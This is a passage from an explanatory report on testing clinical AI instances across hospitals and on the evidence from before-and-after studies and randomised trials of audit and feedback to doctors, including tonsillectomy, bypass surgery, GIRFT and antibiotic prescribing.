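In ordinary use, the hospitals see only the 18% and the 9%. The other two figures make it possible to get from one to the other in steps, and there are two routes:

1. Change the instance first. On hospital A's records, replacing instance A with instance B lowers the rate from 18% to 12%, or 6 points. Changing to hospital B's records then lowers it from 12% to 9%, or 3 points.
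2. Change the records first. Under instance A, moving to hospital B's records lowers the rate from 18% to 13%, or 5 points. Replacing the instance then lowers it from 13% to 9%, or 4 points.

The instances account for 6 points by one route and 4 by the other. Neither order has a better claim, so the usual solution is to average them:

Due to the instances: (6 + 4) / 2 = 5 points

Due to the patients and their records: (3 + 5) / 2 = 4 points

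The two parts add up to the full gap of 9 points. The routes disagree because the instances differ more on hospital A's records than on hospital B's. Instance A alerts 1.5 times as often as instance B on hospital A's records and 1.44 times as often on hospital B's. Because these ratios are similar, a lower alert threshold could explain the pattern without instance A handling hospital A's patients unusually. Ratios of 3 and 1 would be a reason to look for something specific to hospital A's records, such as a field that only one instance reads correctly.

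The 4 points reflect how many tests each hospital's staff order as well as how ill its patients are. Local fine-tuning is meant to make instances differ, so the 5 points are not necessarily a fault. The hospitals could check whether the tuning helped by filling in the same table with AUROCs. If it did, each instance should rank its own hospital's patients better than the other instance does.

A full exchange between 20 hospitals would take 400 runs, one for each pairing of an instance with a hospital's records. Running one shared set of records through every instance takes only 20. That is enough to find the unusual instances, and the hospitals could limit the full exchange to those.

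### Models that vary from run to run

A conventional sepsis model gives the same score every time it receives the same record on the same equipment, but a language model may not, because it usually picks each word partly at random. Two identical copies can therefore give different answers about the same patient, and so can a single copy run twice.

Suppose two identical copies of a system read the same 1,000 records, 200 of which are borderline, and each copy flags a borderline record at random half the time. The copies will disagree about roughly 100 records. Their overall alert rates will hardly change, because the random choices mostly cancel out, leaving a standard deviation of only about 0.7 percentage points in each copy's rate. A single run may therefore be enough to compare alert rates, but not to determine which patients the copies treat differently.

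Repeated runs solve this by measuring how often each copy disagrees with itself. If copy A flags a record with probability p and copy B flags it with probability q, then:

Disagreement between A and B = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Disagreement of A with itself = 2p(1 − p)

Disagreement of B with itself = 2q(1 − q)

Subtracting the copies' average rate of disagreement with themselves from their rate of disagreement with each other leaves (p − q)², which is zero when the copies behave alike. For a borderline record in the example, p and q are both 0.5, all three disagreement rates are 0.5, and the difference is zero. If p were 0.9 and q were 0.3, the copies would disagree with each other 66% of the time and with themselves 30% of the time on average, leaving 0.36. Testers should also run all the copies at about the same time, in case the vendor updates the model between tests.

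### Errors that the test misses

A hospital has to monitor the system on its own patients to find faults such as a broken laboratory data feed, which a tester who types in a lactate result would miss. If the alerts aren't live yet, the hospital can do this without showing them to staff.

The test also does not cover what staff do with the output. The Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012) describes two children's intensive care units, in Pittsburgh and Seattle, that installed the same ordering software and so might have received the same score on a same-case test. Deaths rose significantly in Pittsburgh but not in Seattle, and the report suggests that the way each hospital introduced the software may explain the difference.

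Artificial cases can also be too easy. A simulated patient with a high fever, low blood pressure and a complete set of blood results would probably set off every copy of a sepsis model, so the test would show no differences between hospitals. Leapfrog's test had this problem with orders for drugs to which the patient was allergic. Hospitals were catching 98% of these orders by 2018, and the test no longer includes them. The most informative cases for AI would be close to the alert threshold, with the gaps and delays of real records.

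Hospitals may prepare for a test if they know what is in it. *Computerized order entry systems may miss medication errors* (Dolan, 2010) reports that the University of Maryland Medical Center found gaps in its first test, added more of the drug combinations Leapfrog had used, and earned full marks the following year. Its patients were presumably safer from those combinations, but the new score was a weaker measure of how well the system handled others. Leapfrog now varies the questions and doesn't tell hospitals which orders they missed, except for potentially fatal ones. AI vendors could go further and train a model on published test cases, so the organisers would have to keep the cases secret and replace some of them each year.

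### Privacy and contracts

Leapfrog's test uses fictional patients, which avoids the privacy problem. Hospitals need legal permission to exchange real records, and removing names may not hide a patient's identity when a doctor's notes describe an unusual illness or family. If the vendor runs the model on its own computers, it receives the test records and could use them for training, which would make them unsuitable for later tests.

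Another option is to move the model instead of the records. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software that can run the same packaged model on several hospitals' image archives without any data leaving the hospitals. If hospitals A and B exchanged instances, they could fill in all four cells of the table above and share only the totals. This would compare the models and thresholds but miss faults in field mapping, because the packaged model would not include its original data connections.

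The vendor would also have to agree. A contract may forbid a hospital from copying the model, letting another hospital run it or publishing the results. A model fine-tuned on one hospital's records may also reveal something about those patients. Hospitals should ask for the right to run outside test cases and share the scores before they sign, when they have the most bargaining power.

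## Before-and-after studies of feedback to areas and hospitals

Leapfrog's hospitals improved after they saw their scores, and doctors have often changed their practice after seeing how it differed from their neighbours'. Most of the early evidence comes from before-and-after studies, in which researchers measure a rate, give doctors the figures and measure the rate again. Hospitals will probably judge repairs to their AI systems in much the same way. A before-and-after comparison can't show on its own what caused a change, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on whether anyone traced how the figures led to the change.

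### Tonsillectomy in Vermont

In Stowe, Vermont, 70% of children had had their tonsils removed by age 15, compared with 20% in neighbouring Waterbury, according to Dartmouth Medicine's *Braveheart*. Wennberg and his colleagues gave doctors in 13 Vermont hospital areas the figures on this variation and followed tonsillectomy rates from 1969 to 1973. They reported in the journal *Pediatrics* in 1977 that the average rate had fallen by 46%.

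In 12 of the 13 areas, there was no documented link between the feedback and a change in practice. The exception was Morrisville, which had the highest rate. Its doctors reviewed their reasons for operating and began using second opinions.

Morrisville alone can't account for the statewide fall. Suppose the 13 areas' rates averaged 1 per 100 children and so added up to 13. A fall of 46% would take about 6 off that total. Even if Morrisville's rate had started at 3 and fallen to zero, about half the statewide fall would have come from areas where nobody could show that the feedback had any effect.

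Doctors in those areas may have read the figures and operated less. But tonsillectomy was losing favour across the United States by then, and some of Vermont's fall would probably have happened anyway. The operation had declined before without any feedback. *The Impact of Regional Health Services Research on Health and Health Care* (Goodman, 2019) reproduces Glover's figures, which show that tonsillectomies among schoolchildren in England and Wales fell by a third, from 110,239 in 1931 to 73,259 in 1934. Glover did not publish his comparison of districts until 1938.

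Doctors had defended the variation by saying it was inevitable as long as nobody knew the right rate. Wennberg replied in 1977 that this defence "cannot justify the future", partly because of the cost. In Maine, tonsillectomies cost 85 cents per resident in areas where few children had them and $4.55 in areas where many did. Later evidence suggests that the decline in tonsillectomies did little harm. Goodman cites a 1984 randomised trial in children with unusually severe throat infections, in which surgery prevented an average of 1.2 sore throats per child a year over three years. Most children whom doctors referred for the operation were less ill than those in the trial.

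### Regression to the mean

Morrisville's own fall needs a further check, because an area with the highest rate in one year tends to have a lower rate later even if nothing changes. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs because the highest rate is usually high partly by chance, and chance is unlikely to push it as high again.

If 13 areas each have 2,000 children and the same true tonsillectomy rate of 1% a year, each will average 20 operations a year. By chance alone, the highest of the 13 counts in any one year will be about 28. The following year that area can expect 20 again, a fall of 29%. If an official had sent a warning letter to only that area, the letter would appear to have caused the fall, even though the same fall was expected without it.

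Real areas do differ, so an extreme area usually moves only part of the way back:

Expected next count = average + r × (observed count − average)

Here r is the share of the variance between areas that is real. Suppose the areas' true averages have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8, and so a variance of 64. Chance adds a variance of about 20, so r is 64 / 84, or 0.76. If an area had 44 operations one year, we would then expect about 38 the next (20 + 0.76 × 24), a fall of 13% with no change in practice.

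Averaging several years of data from before the feedback reduces regression to the mean, because chance affects larger counts less. A better method is to compare an area that received feedback with an equally extreme one that did not. Regression to the mean does not explain the 46% fall across Vermont, because the lowest areas tend to rise as the highest ones fall, which leaves the overall average about the same. A national downward trend could explain it, however, because it would affect every area.

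### Hysterectomy in Saskatchewan and Ticino

Hysterectomies in Saskatchewan rose by 72% between 1964 and 1971, while the number of women over 15 rose by about 8%. The College of Physicians and Surgeons, which licenses the province's doctors, went further than circulating figures. It set up a committee that listed acceptable reasons for the operation and checked hospital records against the list. Frank Dyck and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1977. At the seven hospitals the committee reviewed, the share of hysterectomies it judged unjustified fell from 24% at the first review to 8% at the second. The provincial total fell by about a third between 1970 and 1974.

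It is easier to see how the review could have changed practice here than in most of Vermont, because the committee judged individual operations. But doctors who know the list can also learn to write their notes to match it, which would lower the share of operations judged unjustified without preventing any. The fall in the total number of operations is harder to explain by changes in note-writing. However, the review followed a steep rise, so some of the fall could have been a return from an unusual peak.

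A Swiss study had a comparison area, which the Vermont and Saskatchewan results lack. *Effect of information campaign by the mass media on hysterectomy rates* (1988) describes a 1984 campaign that told the public in the canton of Ticino about hysterectomy rates and the need for the operation. The rate fell by 25.8% after the campaign began, while in the canton of Bern, which had no campaign, it rose by 1%. A general Swiss trend is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but with only one canton in each group, some other local event in Ticino could still be responsible. The campaign also reached patients, who may have begun to question their doctors' advice.

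### The Maine study groups

Doctors in Maine set up the Maine Medical Assessment Foundation, whose study groups met to look at figures for small areas and discuss how they made decisions. *Partnering with Physicians to Achieve Quality Improvement* (Conway, Keller and Wennberg, 1995) reports that hundreds of the state's doctors took part and that the model spread to New Hampshire and Vermont in 1991.

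The orthopaedic group studied five injuries and five operations. Keller, Soule and colleagues (1990), in *Dealing with geographic variations in the use of hospitals*, found that surgeons' decisions varied least for broken ankles and hips, and most for broken forearms, damaged knees and lower back sprains. They attributed most of the variation to disagreement about the best treatment, and reported that feedback reduced the variation. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Modus operandi* (1984) reports an earlier success, in which high hysterectomy rates in one area of Maine dropped after doctors saw the figures. This is weaker evidence, because regression to the mean can produce the same result.

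Keller's group reported a reduction in variation, whereas the main result in Vermont was a fall in the average. One can change without the other. *Can clinical guidelines reduce variation in transfusion practice*, a before-and-after study of blood transfusion in heart surgery, warns that guidelines may improve average care and still increase variation, and that very few studies have measured the effect of an intervention on variation. By 2007–10, tonsillectomy rates in northern New England were low but still varied fourfold between areas, from 0.26 to 1.10 per 100 children in Goodman's figures.

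### Bypass surgery in northern New England

The best-known success of feedback concerns deaths after heart surgery. In 1987, after the federal government published hospital death rates for Medicare patients, heart surgery centres in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont formed the Northern New England Cardiovascular Disease Study Group. Within two years they had data on about 3,000 coronary bypass operations. Mortality ranged from 2.3% to 5.7% between hospitals after risk adjustment, and from 2.2% to 9.3% between surgeons (Iribarne, Leavitt and colleagues, 2020, *The 30-Year Influence of a Regional Consortium on Quality Improvement*).

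The group responded in 1990 and 1991 with a programme for all 23 heart surgeons in the three states. The surgeons received their own results alongside those of their hospital and the region, and trained in quality improvement. They also visited other hospitals to watch everything that happened before and after a bypass operation (AHRQ, *Ischemic heart disease PORT examines in-hospital death rates for CABG patients*). Hospitals mapped their own procedures step by step.

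O'Connor, Plume and colleagues (1996), in *A regional intervention to improve the hospital mortality*, counted 74 fewer deaths than expected in the next 6,488 operations, a reduction of 24%, which implies roughly 234 deaths instead of 308. The reduction was fairly consistent across kinds of patients and coincided with the programme.

In *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, Ghali, Ash and colleagues (1997) studied Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting of surgeons' or hospitals' results. Mortality after bypass surgery at the state's 12 heart surgery hospitals fell from 4.7% in 1990 to 3.5% in 1992 and 3.3% in 1994. The fall by 1992 was 26% before risk adjustment, slightly more than northern New England's 24%, and 35% after risk adjustment.

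Massachusetts is an imperfect comparison. The risk adjustment used administrative records, and fuller coding could have made later patients look sicker than they were, though this would not affect the unadjusted 26%. Massachusetts surgeons could also have picked up ideas from colleagues across the state line. But Ghali and colleagues found that unadjusted death rates among Medicare patients followed similar trends across the United States, and 23 surgeons in New England are unlikely to have caused that.

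AHRQ reports that mortality in northern New England showed no consistent trend before the programme began. This gives the programme only limited support, because a steady decline of a few percent a year would have been difficult to see. The region had about 1,500 operations a year and a death rate near 4.7%, or roughly 70 deaths a year, and chance alone could move that number between about 53 and 87.

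*Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (Hannan, Vaughan Sarrazin and colleagues, 2003) offers some support for such programmes. It used Medicare data from 1994 to 1999 to compare five regions that published surgical results or ran organised improvement programmes with the rest of the country. The risk-adjusted odds of death were 21% lower in the five regions. Those regions might have been better to begin with, so the change over time is stronger evidence. New Jersey was the only region to start its programme during those years and the only one where mortality fell significantly. An effective programme would produce this pattern, but the evidence comes from only one state.

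The northern New England group still meets three times a year to review its results. Iribarne and colleagues, who belong to the group, report that mortality fell from 3.4% in 1987–1999 to 1.8% in 2012–2017, even though patients' expected risk rose. The national figure for 2017 was also 1.8%.

Iribarne and colleagues also say they can't tell from their data which early measure reduced deaths. Feedback, training, visits and process mapping all began at about the same time, so even if the programme caused the whole reduction, feedback alone may have contributed little. One later step is easier to follow. The group identified low-output heart failure, in which the heart pumps too little blood after surgery, as the main cause of death and worked to prevent it. It affected 9.1% of patients in the late 1990s and 4.7% in 2012–2017.

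### National programmes in England

The NHS Atlas of Variation, first published in November 2010, mapped 34 measures of spending, activity and outcomes across England's 151 primary care trusts, the bodies that bought care for local populations at the time. It was intended to prompt local investigation and included no targets or rankings.

Schang, Morton and colleagues (2014), in *From data to decisions*, asked the trusts what they had done with the Atlas. Of the 53 that replied, 44 knew about it, 37 thought it applied to local decisions and 28 had used it in some way. Only 18 had looked further into the causes of variation. The trusts that didn't reply were probably less interested. Many of those that used the Atlas concentrated on measures where they were in the highest or lowest fifth, and some assumed that a middling rate was the right one. The government was also about to abolish the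 trusts, which probably discouraged them from using it.

The Atlas had more effect where it was obvious whether a rate should rise or fall. In two trusts, fewer than 30% of people with diabetes had received nine recommended checks, compared with over 70% in the best trust, and the maps helped persuade family doctors that they could do better. However, Schang and colleagues studied how people used the Atlas and did not measure whether care changed.

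Getting It Right First Time (GIRFT) sends each hospital trust (an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals) a pack comparing it with others on over 100 measures. A senior clinician then visits to discuss the results. GIRFT began in orthopaedics in 2012 and now covers dozens of specialties, and a review of chronic pain services was under way in November 2026 (Daisley, 2026, *GIRFT's early findings and priorities for chronic pain services*).

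*Mixed methods evaluation of the Getting it Right First Time programme* (Barratt, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) was the first independent evaluation, and it used records of 736,088 hip and knee replacements at 126 trusts. The programme aimed for fewer operations by surgeons who rarely did them, fewer uncemented hip implants in older patients, and less keyhole knee surgery, which it regarded as ineffective.

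| | 2009–2012 | 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hip replacements by low-volume surgeons | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Knee replacements by low-volume surgeons | 18.6% | 13.4% |
| Uncemented hip implants in patients over 65 | 31.7% | 22.6% |
| Keyhole surgery in the year before a knee replacement | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| Average stay after hip replacement | 5.6 days | 4.3 days |
| Emergency readmission after hip replacement | 4.7% | 4.6% |

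Barratt and colleagues concluded that nobody could reliably isolate GIRFT's contribution to these improvements. Many of them had begun before 2012, and other national schemes had the same goals. The GIRFT team's own evaluation in 2020 attributed all the change since 2013–14 to the programme, and on that basis credited it with £696 million of "financial opportunities".

Researchers could learn more about the effect of the visits because trusts had them at different times between 2013 and 2017. They compared each trust before and after its first visit, allowing for the national trend. Afterwards, the trusts visited earliest had fewer operations by low-volume surgeons, while those visited later had more, and their patients stayed slightly longer in hospital. The measurable savings came to £431,848, and the visits cost £491,420. The before-and-after comparison may slightly understate GIRFT's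 effect, since trusts could have acted on its national reports, or on news from neighbouring trusts, before their own visits.

Interviews with 59 staff at six trusts help explain the small effect. Aspinal, Ledger and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the national Getting it Right First Time orthopaedic programme*, found that all six had improved their care but that staff attributed very few of the improvements directly to GIRFT. Some used its data to win support for plans they already had. Staff at all six complained that the visits gave them too little opportunity to question or discuss the data. Trusts short of beds or money had more urgent concerns.

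A newer GIRFT scheme, Further Faster 20, aims to shorten waiting lists at 20 trusts in areas where many people are out of the workforce. GIRFT's *Report shows waiting lists reduced three times faster* reports that lists at these trusts fell by 4.2% in the year to October 2025, compared with 1.4% nationally. GIRFT describes its evaluations as internal and not independent. When ministers made a similar claim after only four months, an analysis by the Health Foundation, a charity, found it premature, according to HSJ's *Streeting accused of prematurely hailing success of elective scheme*. The trusts also made several changes at once, including sending patients straight for tests, reorganising clinics and using AI dictation, according to a UK government press release.

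Adding controls doesn't always show whether guidance caused a change. *De-implementation of healthcare interventions post-COVID-19* (2026) evaluates English guidance from November 2020 that discouraged certain procedures and tests. By February 2022, use of six of the 12 it examined had fallen significantly below that of their controls, with five of the six done 20% to 57% less often than expected. For four of the six, the gap came from a larger fall during the pandemic, when hospitals may have postponed them more readily than other procedures.

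### What the cases suggest for AI

None of these programmes involved clinical AI, so any lessons for it are inferences. Where researchers could trace how figures led to a change, the people who received the figures had then examined how the work was done. Morrisville's doctors reconsidered their reasons for operating, Saskatchewan's committee read the records, and New England's surgeons watched each other's teams. The Atlas often reached people who had neither the time nor the staff to do this.

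A hospital whose sepsis model misses too many cases could review each one to see when staff drew the blood, when the result reached the model, what score the model gave, and whether an alert appeared on anyone's screen. Visits to other hospitals could also help. In the four-site study of Epic's model, early blood counts were missing far more often at Michigan than at Emory. Michigan's staff might learn more by spending a day in Emory's emergency departments than by comparing AUROCs again.

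Regression to the mean will make repairs to AI look more effective than they are, just as it does with feedback to doctors. Suppose 20 hospitals run equally good copies of a model with a true sensitivity of 80%, and each measures it on 100 patients with sepsis. The worst result will be about 72%. If the vendor then repairs that hospital's model, sensitivity in the next 100 patients with sepsis will probably be near 80%, even if the repair did nothing. The hospital can rule out luck by running the same old records through the model before and after the repair.

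Background trends could mislead hospitals in the same way. If a vendor improves its model for every customer in the month that a hospital group starts sending performance reports, the reports will appear to work. The group would need figures from hospitals that got the update but not the reports, just as Ghali and colleagues had figures from a state without a programme. It could also stagger the reports. Barratt and colleagues recommend that national programmes consider a stepped-wedge design, in which all sites eventually take part but start at different times, usually in random order. Twenty hospitals could draw lots for their starting month, and those still waiting would show what happens without feedback.

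## Randomised trials of audit and feedback

In before-and-after studies, it is uncertain how much of an improvement the feedback caused. Randomised trials assign participants by chance to receive feedback or not, so national trends and regression to the mean affect both groups about equally. The difference between the groups is therefore a fair estimate of the feedback's effect.

*Data feedback and behavioural change intervention to improve primary care prescribing safety* reports a trial in 262 Scottish general practices. One group received quarterly figures on their high-risk prescribing of antipsychotics, anti-inflammatory painkillers and drugs that prevent blood clots. Over 15 months, the share of patients with a high-risk prescription fell from 5.9% to 4.6% in this group. It also fell from 6.0% to 5.1% in the control group, which received only educational material and help with finding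 the patients concerned, so about two-thirds of the improvement would probably have happened without the figures.

### The Cochrane review

The largest summary of these trials is *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025), published by Cochrane, which reviews evidence on health care. It covers 292 trials found in searches up to June 2020. Doctors received the feedback in 81% of the trials. Nearly half the trials concerned prescribing, and about a third concerned test ordering.

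The reviewers used 177 of the trials to compare feedback with no feedback on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient received a recommended drug. The median gain in desired practice was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6 points. The weighted mean was higher, at 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.1 to 8.2. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderately certain, which in Cochrane's grading means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different.

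The mean is higher than the median partly because a few trials had very large gains. Suppose five trials find gains of 0, 1, 3, 8 and 20 points. The median is 3, but the 20-point gain pulls the mean up to 6.4. Weighting can widen the difference. If the trial with the largest gain counted twice as much as each of the others, the weighted mean would be 8.7.

Ivers and colleagues weighted the results by effective sample size, which allows for the fact that one doctor's patients tend to get similar treatment:

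Effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of patients, m is the number per doctor, and ρ measures how similarly each doctor treats their patients. If 10 doctors each have 100 patients and ρ is 0.05, the 1,000 patients provide only as much information as 168 independent patients.

The median is less encouraging for a hospital planning a single programme. Half the results were below 2.7 points, and at least a quarter showed no gain or a loss. Feedback may not account for all of the gains, because most trials combined it with something else. Clinicians received education in 56% of the study arms and reminders in 15%, and trials with more of these extras had larger effects. The reviewers also judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias.

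The previous Cochrane review, from 2012, covered 140 trials and found a median gain of 4.3 points, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*. The lower median in the new review does not necessarily mean that feedback has become less effective, since Ivers and colleagues extracted all the data again and included many more trials. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* recalculated the average effect as each new trial appeared and found that it had been stable since 2003, when the analysis included only 30 trials. By then it was fairly clear that feedback worked a little, but much less clear how to make it work better.

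### Features of more effective feedback

In theory, feedback works as a loop. Doctors compare their results with a goal, notice a gap and act to close it. The next report shows them whether they succeeded.

Audit and feedback can fail at any stage. *Impact of provider feedback on quality improvement in rehabilitation services* (2025), a non-randomised study, followed institutions that received their own results alongside benchmarks. They made no significant progress on the measures where they had most room to improve. Earlier research cited in the study suggests why. Some staff thought their results were already good enough or didn't consider the measure important, so they had no goal to work towards. Others saw no practical way to improve, or lacked their organisation's support.

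Ivers and colleagues looked for features that distinguished trials with larger gains from those with smaller ones. The table sorts these features by their place in the loop.

| Stage | Linked to larger gains | No clear link |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and comparison | Comparison with top performers or a benchmark; data on the individual instead of the team | Comparison with the average of all peers; number of measures in the audit |
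| Delivery | A local champion whom the recipient already knew; interactive delivery, such as a discussion | – |
| Action | Help with using the feedback (facilitation); an action plan | Recipients helping to write the action plan |

Most of these results fit the theory. When doctors see only the average, roughly half of them learn they are already above it and have no gap to close. When they see only their team's figure, each can assume somebody else is responsible for the problem. An action plan helps people who accept they have a problem but don't know what to do about it.

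Gains were also larger where initial performance was low. In a trial at 25 Chinese clinics, doctors attended monthly meetings to review their prescribing to children with coughs and colds. *Long-term outcomes of an educational intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing* reports that the programme reduced antibiotic prescribing by 29 percentage points. There was much room for reduction: in the one county with longer follow-up, 84% of the children's prescriptions at participating clinics had included an antibiotic before the programme. But the doctors also received guidelines and training in how to talk to patients, and parents received leaflets, so the meetings may account for only part of the fall.

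### Comparisons between trials and within them

The features in the table come from meta-regression, which treats each trial as one data point and fits an equation along these lines:

Gain = a + b × feature + c × baseline performance + d × number of extra measures + error

The coefficient b is the average difference in gain between trials with a feature and trials without it, after allowing for baseline performance and extras such as education. Although each trial randomised its participants, the features were not randomly assigned to trials. For example, researchers who can recruit a respected local champion may be working in hospitals whose staff were already keen to improve.

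This may explain the review's most surprising result, that repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains. The 2012 review had found the opposite. Suppose repeating a report always adds 2 points, but researchers tend to use single reports for easy problems and repeated ones for stubborn problems. A single report gains 10 points on an easy problem and 3 on a stubborn one, so repeated reports gain 12 and 5. If 80% of single-report trials are on easy problems, their average gain is 8.6 points. If only 20% of repeated-report trials are, their average is 6.4. Repetition would appear to reduce the gain by 2.2 points even though it helped in every case.

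*Audit and feedback to change diagnostic image ordering practices*, a review of feedback on medical scans, found no link across its trials between the number of feedback reports and the size of the effect. The largest effects came from studies with one or two reports. But within the study with the largest effect, two reports reduced ordering more than one did.

A head-to-head trial avoids the problem by randomly assigning people to different versions of the feedback. Such trials were rare for a long time. *What do we know about how to do audit and feedback?* describes an earlier review in which only five of 85 trials compared methods of feedback directly. Ivers and colleagues had more head-to-head trials to draw on. In these, feedback worked better when it compared recipients with their peers and when reports were designed so that recipients could pick out the most important clinical problems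 and act on them.

The direct evidence on repeating feedback is mixed. *Mailed feedback to primary care physicians on antibiotic prescribing* (Schwartz, Shuldiner and colleagues, 2024) cites a Scottish trial in which three reports in a year worked no better than two. Extra reports may stop helping after the first or second, which is less worrying than what the meta-regression suggests.

Programme intensity has so far been easier to study by comparing trials. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (2025) reviewed attempts to reduce care that does patients little good. Education combined with feedback lowered the odds of such care by 41% in higher-intensity programmes and by 18% in lower-intensity ones. The reviewers rated the credibility of this difference as only moderate.

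### Trials on antibiotic prescribing

Antibiotics are a common subject for feedback trials because doctors often prescribe them for coughs and colds, which the drugs don't cure, and because prescriptions are easy to count.

Meeker and colleagues (2016) studied 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles over 18 months. They randomly assigned the clinicians to one or more of three interventions, or to none. In one, the electronic record displayed alternatives to antibiotics. In another, it displayed a prompt to justify each antibiotic in writing. The third was peer comparison, a monthly email that compared each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with those of the best performers. Prescribing fell in every group, including the controls, but fell significantly further with written justification and with peer comparison.

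The researchers then stopped all three interventions and monitored prescribing for another year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing.

| | When the interventions stopped | One year later | Gap from controls at the start | Gap one year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 14.2% | 11.8% | – | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
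| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 5.5 points |

Only the peer comparison group still did significantly better than the controls after a year. Its lead shrank by 3.9 points, 2.4 of them because the controls kept improving. The researchers suggested that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts in the record disappeared, whereas peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image. This is plausible but uncertain, because the clinicians were volunteers, some had received more than one intervention, and in an earlier trial of feedback inappropriate prescribing had returned to its old level once the reports stopped. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, a later non-randomised study, found that part of the improvement lasted after monthly peer comparison ended.

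Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016) tested a single letter on a national scale in *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*. They identified 1,581 English general practices in the top fifth of their area for antibiotic prescribing and randomly chose 791 to receive feedback. England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to every doctor in those practices, telling them that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of practices nearby. The letter also suggested three actions, such as giving patients a delayed prescription to use only if they didn't get better.

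Over the next six months, the practices that received the letter prescribed 3.3% fewer antibiotics than the others, or about 73,000 fewer items. Printing and postage came to £4,335, around 6p for each prescription avoided. The same trial tested posters and leaflets for patients, which had no significant effect over the four months studied. Hallsworth and colleagues couldn't tell which part of the letter worked, because every letter included both the comparison and the advice and came from an eminent sender.

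Schwartz and colleagues studied 5,046 family doctors in Ontario, Canada, not only high prescribers. They sent 4,041 of them a letter in January 2022 and the same letter again in February. It showed each doctor's antibiotic prescribing to patients aged 65 and over, the median for other doctors, and the rate among the lowest-prescribing quarter, which it presented as a realistic target. Over six months, the doctors who were sent the letter prescribed 5% fewer antibiotics than the controls, and the results were similar after a year.

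The Ontario trial also tested case-mix adjustment. Doctors often dismiss feedback because they believe their patients are different, so the researchers gave half of the recipients figures adjusted for type of practice and for patients' age, sex, illnesses and social circumstances, and told them that the comparison was fair. These doctors prescribed about 1% more than those who saw raw figures, with a confidence interval from no difference to 3% more. Adjustment did not persuade doctors to prescribe less, but it may still be necessary for accuracy, since raw figures can single out a doctor whose patients really are sicker.

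Two large Swiss trials found no overall effect. *Personalized Prescription Feedback Using Routinely Collected Data to Reduce Antibiotic Use* (Hemkens, Saccilotto and colleagues, 2017) studied the 2,900 primary care doctors with the highest antibiotic prescription rates. Half received quarterly reports for two years. In the first year they prescribed 0.8% more than the controls, with a confidence interval from 2.6% less to 4.3% more. In the second year they prescribed 1.7% less, and the interval again included no effect. Prescribing to children aged 6 to 18 was 8.6% lower in the first year, but the difference faded in the second. The researchers examined several age groups and types of antibiotic, so this isolated result could easily be due to chance.

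The second Swiss trial, in 2018 and 2019, covered 3,426 doctors and had a more precise result. In the second year of quarterly reports, prescribing was 0.1% lower with feedback than without it, and the confidence interval ran from 1.2% lower to 1.0% higher.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the Swiss results. *Effectiveness and safety of electronically delivered prescribing feedback and decision support*, a British trial, points out that the first trial's reports were quarterly, not monthly, and that Swiss doctors already prescribed few antibiotics. According to SHEA's *Adding to the mix*, the researchers in the second trial mentioned delays in the data, a lack of information on diagnoses, and a rise in flu-like illness.

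Some of these explanations are weak. England's letter went out only once and still worked. The figures in Ontario's letters were almost a year old when they arrived, and they covered all antibiotic prescribing without a breakdown by diagnosis. A rise in flu-like illness would have affected both groups, although it could have left doctors with less room to cut back. Low initial prescribing is a better explanation, and it fits the Cochrane finding that feedback achieves less where performance is already good.

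Xu, Brown and colleagues, in *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (2025), combined 56 trials published up to May 2024, of which 21 measured the total volume of antibiotics prescribed. On average, feedback reduced this volume by 11% (confidence interval 5% to 16%) and unnecessary prescriptions by 23%.

An 11% reduction is much larger than the effects in England, Ontario or Switzerland. Results varied widely between the pooled trials, with an I² of 97% for total volume. In a random-effects analysis, this much variation gives small trials almost as much weight as large ones. Small trials can also offer more intensive help, and those with disappointing results may be less likely to be published. A health service that plans to post letters to thousands of doctors should probably expect a reduction closer to the 3% to 5% seen in England and Ontario, and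 the Swiss trials show that there may be no reduction at all.

### Harms and gaming

Prescribing fewer antibiotics may leave more infections untreated. Hallsworth and colleagues did not collect data on harm, so they couldn't check whether doctors had withheld antibiotics only from patients who didn't need them. The reduction was significant only for penicillins and macrolides, the types usually prescribed for coughs and sore throats. This is mildly reassuring, but doctors also prescribe those drugs for pneumonia. Hallsworth and colleagues note that earlier reviews found no sign that programmes to reduce antibiotic use made treatment less effective.

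Doctors can also improve their figures without improving their care. In the Ontario trial, researchers counted a prescription as unnecessary if the doctor had billed the visit under a condition that rarely needs antibiotics, such as a cold. Doctors could lower that count by recording some colds as pneumonia. Unnecessary prescribing fell by 11%, and the published results don't rule out that relabelling contributed. But relabelling can't explain the 5% fall in total antibiotic prescribing, because that measure doesn't depend on the diagnosis.

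The overall rate has a different weakness, because it counts prescriptions per 1,000 visits. A doctor who wrote 60 prescriptions in 1,000 visits could lower the rate by 5% by adding 53 visits without writing any more prescriptions. There is no evidence that doctors did this. The English trial was less vulnerable to this problem because it measured prescriptions per 1,000 people registered with a practice, adjusted for age and sex.

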